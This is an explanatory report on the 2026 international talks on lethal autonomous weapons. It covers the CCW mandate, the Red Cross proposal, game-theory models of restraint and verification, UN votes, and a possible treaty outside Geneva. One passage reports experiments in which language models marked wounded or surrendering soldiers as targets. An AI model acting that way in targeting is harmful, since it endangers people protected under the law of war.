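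On 4 September 2026, American and Russian opposition still made a result look doubtful (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The next day, the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, announced that the 128 states had reached consensus (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). They had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Omitting its legal nature probably made the agreement possible, but it also left the hardest question to the Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years.

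### The week of 16 November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations on rules to keep machines from killing without human control. Campaigners wanted a binding protocol and a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

The United States instead proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines, according to the NPR report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU, 2026). Russia was more obstructive, blocking the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, and the meeting adjourned (IBTimes UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was not acting in good faith, whereas the American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

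The number of states in favour of a binding treaty depends on how support is counted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists 130 that support one, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Nearly 100 spoke in favour of negotiating one, according to the Swiss report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), and NPR counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable. NPR includes France and Germany in those 50, but The Guardian lists both among the arms-producing countries that prefer a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

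China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may be giving up little, because its earlier papers for the talks defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few armies would want them. To meet the definition, a weapon must, among other things, kill indiscriminately and be impossible to stop once it has started.

Some delegates had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The parties therefore agreed early on Saturday morning to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement,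 while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The new mandate is a little stronger than the one from 2023, because the experts must now draft an instrument rather than only its elements. The United States also accepted two years instead of five. But any state that objected this time can object again in 2028, either to the text or to making it binding. Even if none does, states would still have to ratify the protocol. The laser protocol took almost three years to come into force, and at that pace the first binding rules would apply from about 2031.

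### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict all others. Since 2021 it has suggested limits on the kind of target, on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and on its use near civilians. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

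People need stricter protection than objects partly because their legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that machines cannot read the signs of injury or surrender as a human can. In Vals AI's experiments, language models often marked such soldiers as targets.

A ship's defence gun such as Phalanx would remain legal, because it is predictable, fires at missiles and has a crew that can turn it off. The restrictions would still matter for such guns, because they can also hit aircraft with people on board. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice.

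A Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a marked target would mostly fall outside the proposal, even if it kills a person, because the pilot has selected the target. A Hornet that finds a lorry to attack on its own is a harder case, since the driver dies too. According to Edwards's summary, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". That wording could cover the Hornet, but it might also cover any autonomous attack on a crewed tank, and armies would resist such a broad ban much more strongly.

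The proposal would also not cover a language model that only suggests targets, since a person approves each attack. It would therefore have no effect on the use of Claude in Iran, or on the first reading of the claim more generally, but it would greatly affect the second reading. A weapon that let a language model choose its targets would probably count as unpredictable, but there is no agreed threshold for unpredictability. Image recognisers also make errors that their developers didn't foresee, and states would have to decide how many such errors to allow.

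### Whether existing law is enough

Some states told the conference that it needed no new treaty because the law of war already applies. That law does require an attacker using any weapon to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. On this view, using a weapon that cannot meet those rules is already illegal, so there is no need to ban the weapons that can. A ban might even remove a weapon that hits fewer bystanders than a tired gunner does.

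This argument works better against a broad ban than against rules of any kind. Anews points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The general rules don't specify how much that person must know beforehand. They also applied to mines and lasers, yet states still found it useful to write down what was forbidden. Thöni said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. A text that spells out existing law in more detail therefore seems likely, and the United States might accept it.

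### Why each side arms

Numbers make it easier to see what could end the prisoner's dilemma between two rival states, A and B. Suppose each decides whether to build autonomous weapons and rates the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

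If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. The same goes for B, so both arm and get 2 instead of 3.

Verification can change this. Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme with probability p, and the other state then arms too, which leaves the cheating state with 2 instead of 4. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p on average. This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if p is above one half, so inspectors can miss nearly half of all secret programmes and still deter cheating.

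Repeated dealings can have the same effect without inspectors. Suppose the two states face this choice every year, with a 90 per cent chance each time that they will face it again the next year, and that a state that discovers a breach arms permanently. If a breach stays hidden for k years, a state gains by cheating only if 0.9ᵏ is less than one half. Restraint therefore holds if breaches are discovered within six years, but not if discovery takes seven.

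Better defences change the numbers in the table. If jammers and interceptors reduce the value of arming alone from 4 to 2.5, each state will hold back if it expects the other to. It will still arm if it expects the other to arm, because holding back alone leaves it with 1. If the defences also raise that 1 to 2.5, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. The Red Cross's approach helps here because it leaves defensive guns legal. It is less clear that jamming helps, because in Ukraine it was the main reason for adopting autonomy.

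All of this assumes that both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. A state that expects to win the race may not, and in that case no amount of inspection will persuade it to hold back. President Trump told the UN in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, according to CNews. Russia spent the first day in Geneva arguing about when observers could speak, which suggests that cheating by other states is not its only concern.

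### Checking software

Inspectors have had to distinguish similar-looking weapons before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how a treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

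No instrument can do this when two drones differ only in their software. An inspector could read the code that makes a drone wait for approval, but few armies would show it to a rival, who might learn how to fool the drone. Reading the code is even less useful for the parts that a model has learned from examples. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside such models, but Fujimoto and Benz find that current methods don't produce evidence that all experts would accept. The owner could also install different software the day after the inspection.

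Inspectors could test drones without reading their software, by picking some at random, cutting their radio links on a test range and seeing whether any of them attacks without approval. If 1 per cent of a large fleet had the forbidden software, a sample of 300 would include at least one such drone about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But the test would miss software that an army keeps in reserve for a war.

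In war, each weapon would keep a sealed log of who approved which target and when. The weapon's owner would regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with an international body, so that nobody could alter the log later without being caught. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask to see it. This would work for a ship's gun, but a one-way attack drone destroys its own log, and a jammer may have stopped it from sending a copy.

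The first calculation requires a secret wartime setting to be detected half the time, and these methods would probably not achieve that. Hiding routine use for six years would be much harder, because the enemy captures drones and takes them apart, and crews talk to journalists. Restraint between states that expect to deal with each other for decades therefore looks more realistic than restraint that depends on inspections.

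Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control in the strict sense. They point to confidence-building measures, in which governments tell each other about their research and weapons programmes without agreeing to limits. These would be easier to accept, but they would not stop a state that wanted the weapons.

### Votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided both in the full Assembly and in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes first.

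| Vote | For | Against | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | A UN report on states' views |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | A new UN forum for discussion |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | Completion of the experts' elements, with a view to negotiations |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on rules |

The figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes the 2025 request.

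Support has stayed almost constant as the resolutions have become more demanding, but the opponents have changed. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but voted against the one in October 2026, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained in 2023 and was not among the five opponents in 2026. Russia complained in 2023 that the resolution undermined the expert group in Geneva, where Russia can block decisions. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in early December, but no result for 2026 seems to be public yet.

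These resolutions are not binding, as Computer Weekly notes. But the Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, and it can adopt a text that has failed elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote within days.

### Declarations and summits

Governments have also tried to agree on principles for military AI in general, including software that proposes targets. Although these texts are not binding, American and Chinese support for them has been inconsistent.

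| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against |
| Summit in A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Assembly's 2025 resolution did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. On the same day the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three have made their own commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. They may have objected because the resolution covered whole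 command and communications systems, including those for early warning, not just the decision to launch.

According to CNews, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2026, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation. China's record in the table is less cooperative than its speeches. Russia has promoted its own UN resolution on AI, which explicitly excludes military uses. A committee passed it in November by 79 votes to 57.

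The understanding on human control that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen was also non-binding. In Geneva the same week, American diplomats mentioned the leaders' talks but still resisted a binding treaty.

### A treaty without the main powers

States that want a treaty could write one among themselves outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The landmine treaty took little more than a year to negotiate, so a group that started now might finish before the Geneva deadline.

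Such a treaty would not stop the United States, Russia or Israel from building autonomous weapons, and Ukraine would be unlikely to give up its Hornets under a treaty that did not bind Russia. Most of the governments pushing hardest for rules were not going to build many of them anyway, so the treaty would at first have little direct effect on the number of weapons.

A treaty could do more through trade and alliances. Companies in member states could no longer make or export the banned weapons. That would slow the spread of these weapons to smaller armies and police forces, but not the spread of cheap computers and open-weight models, which have many other uses. If Belgium joined, it would have to decide whether its soldiers could help American forces to use a weapon that Belgium had banned. American planners might then avoid such weapons in joint operations, or Belgium might insist on an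 exception.

A treaty would also help suppliers that want to refuse. The Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic was that nobody had elected its chief executive to decide how armies fight. A company in a country that joined the treaty could cite a rule that governments wrote, and its domestic competitors would have to follow the same rule. This would not help Anthropic in Washington, but it could help in countries whose armies buy from their own AI companies.

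The drawback of leaving Geneva is that the CCW is the forum where the United States, Russia and China all take part. But states could prepare a separate treaty while the experts continue their work in Geneva. In 2028 the opponents would then have to choose between a text they could still weaken and one that other states would adopt without them. The United States, which looked for a compromise in November, might respond to that pressure, but Russia probably would not.
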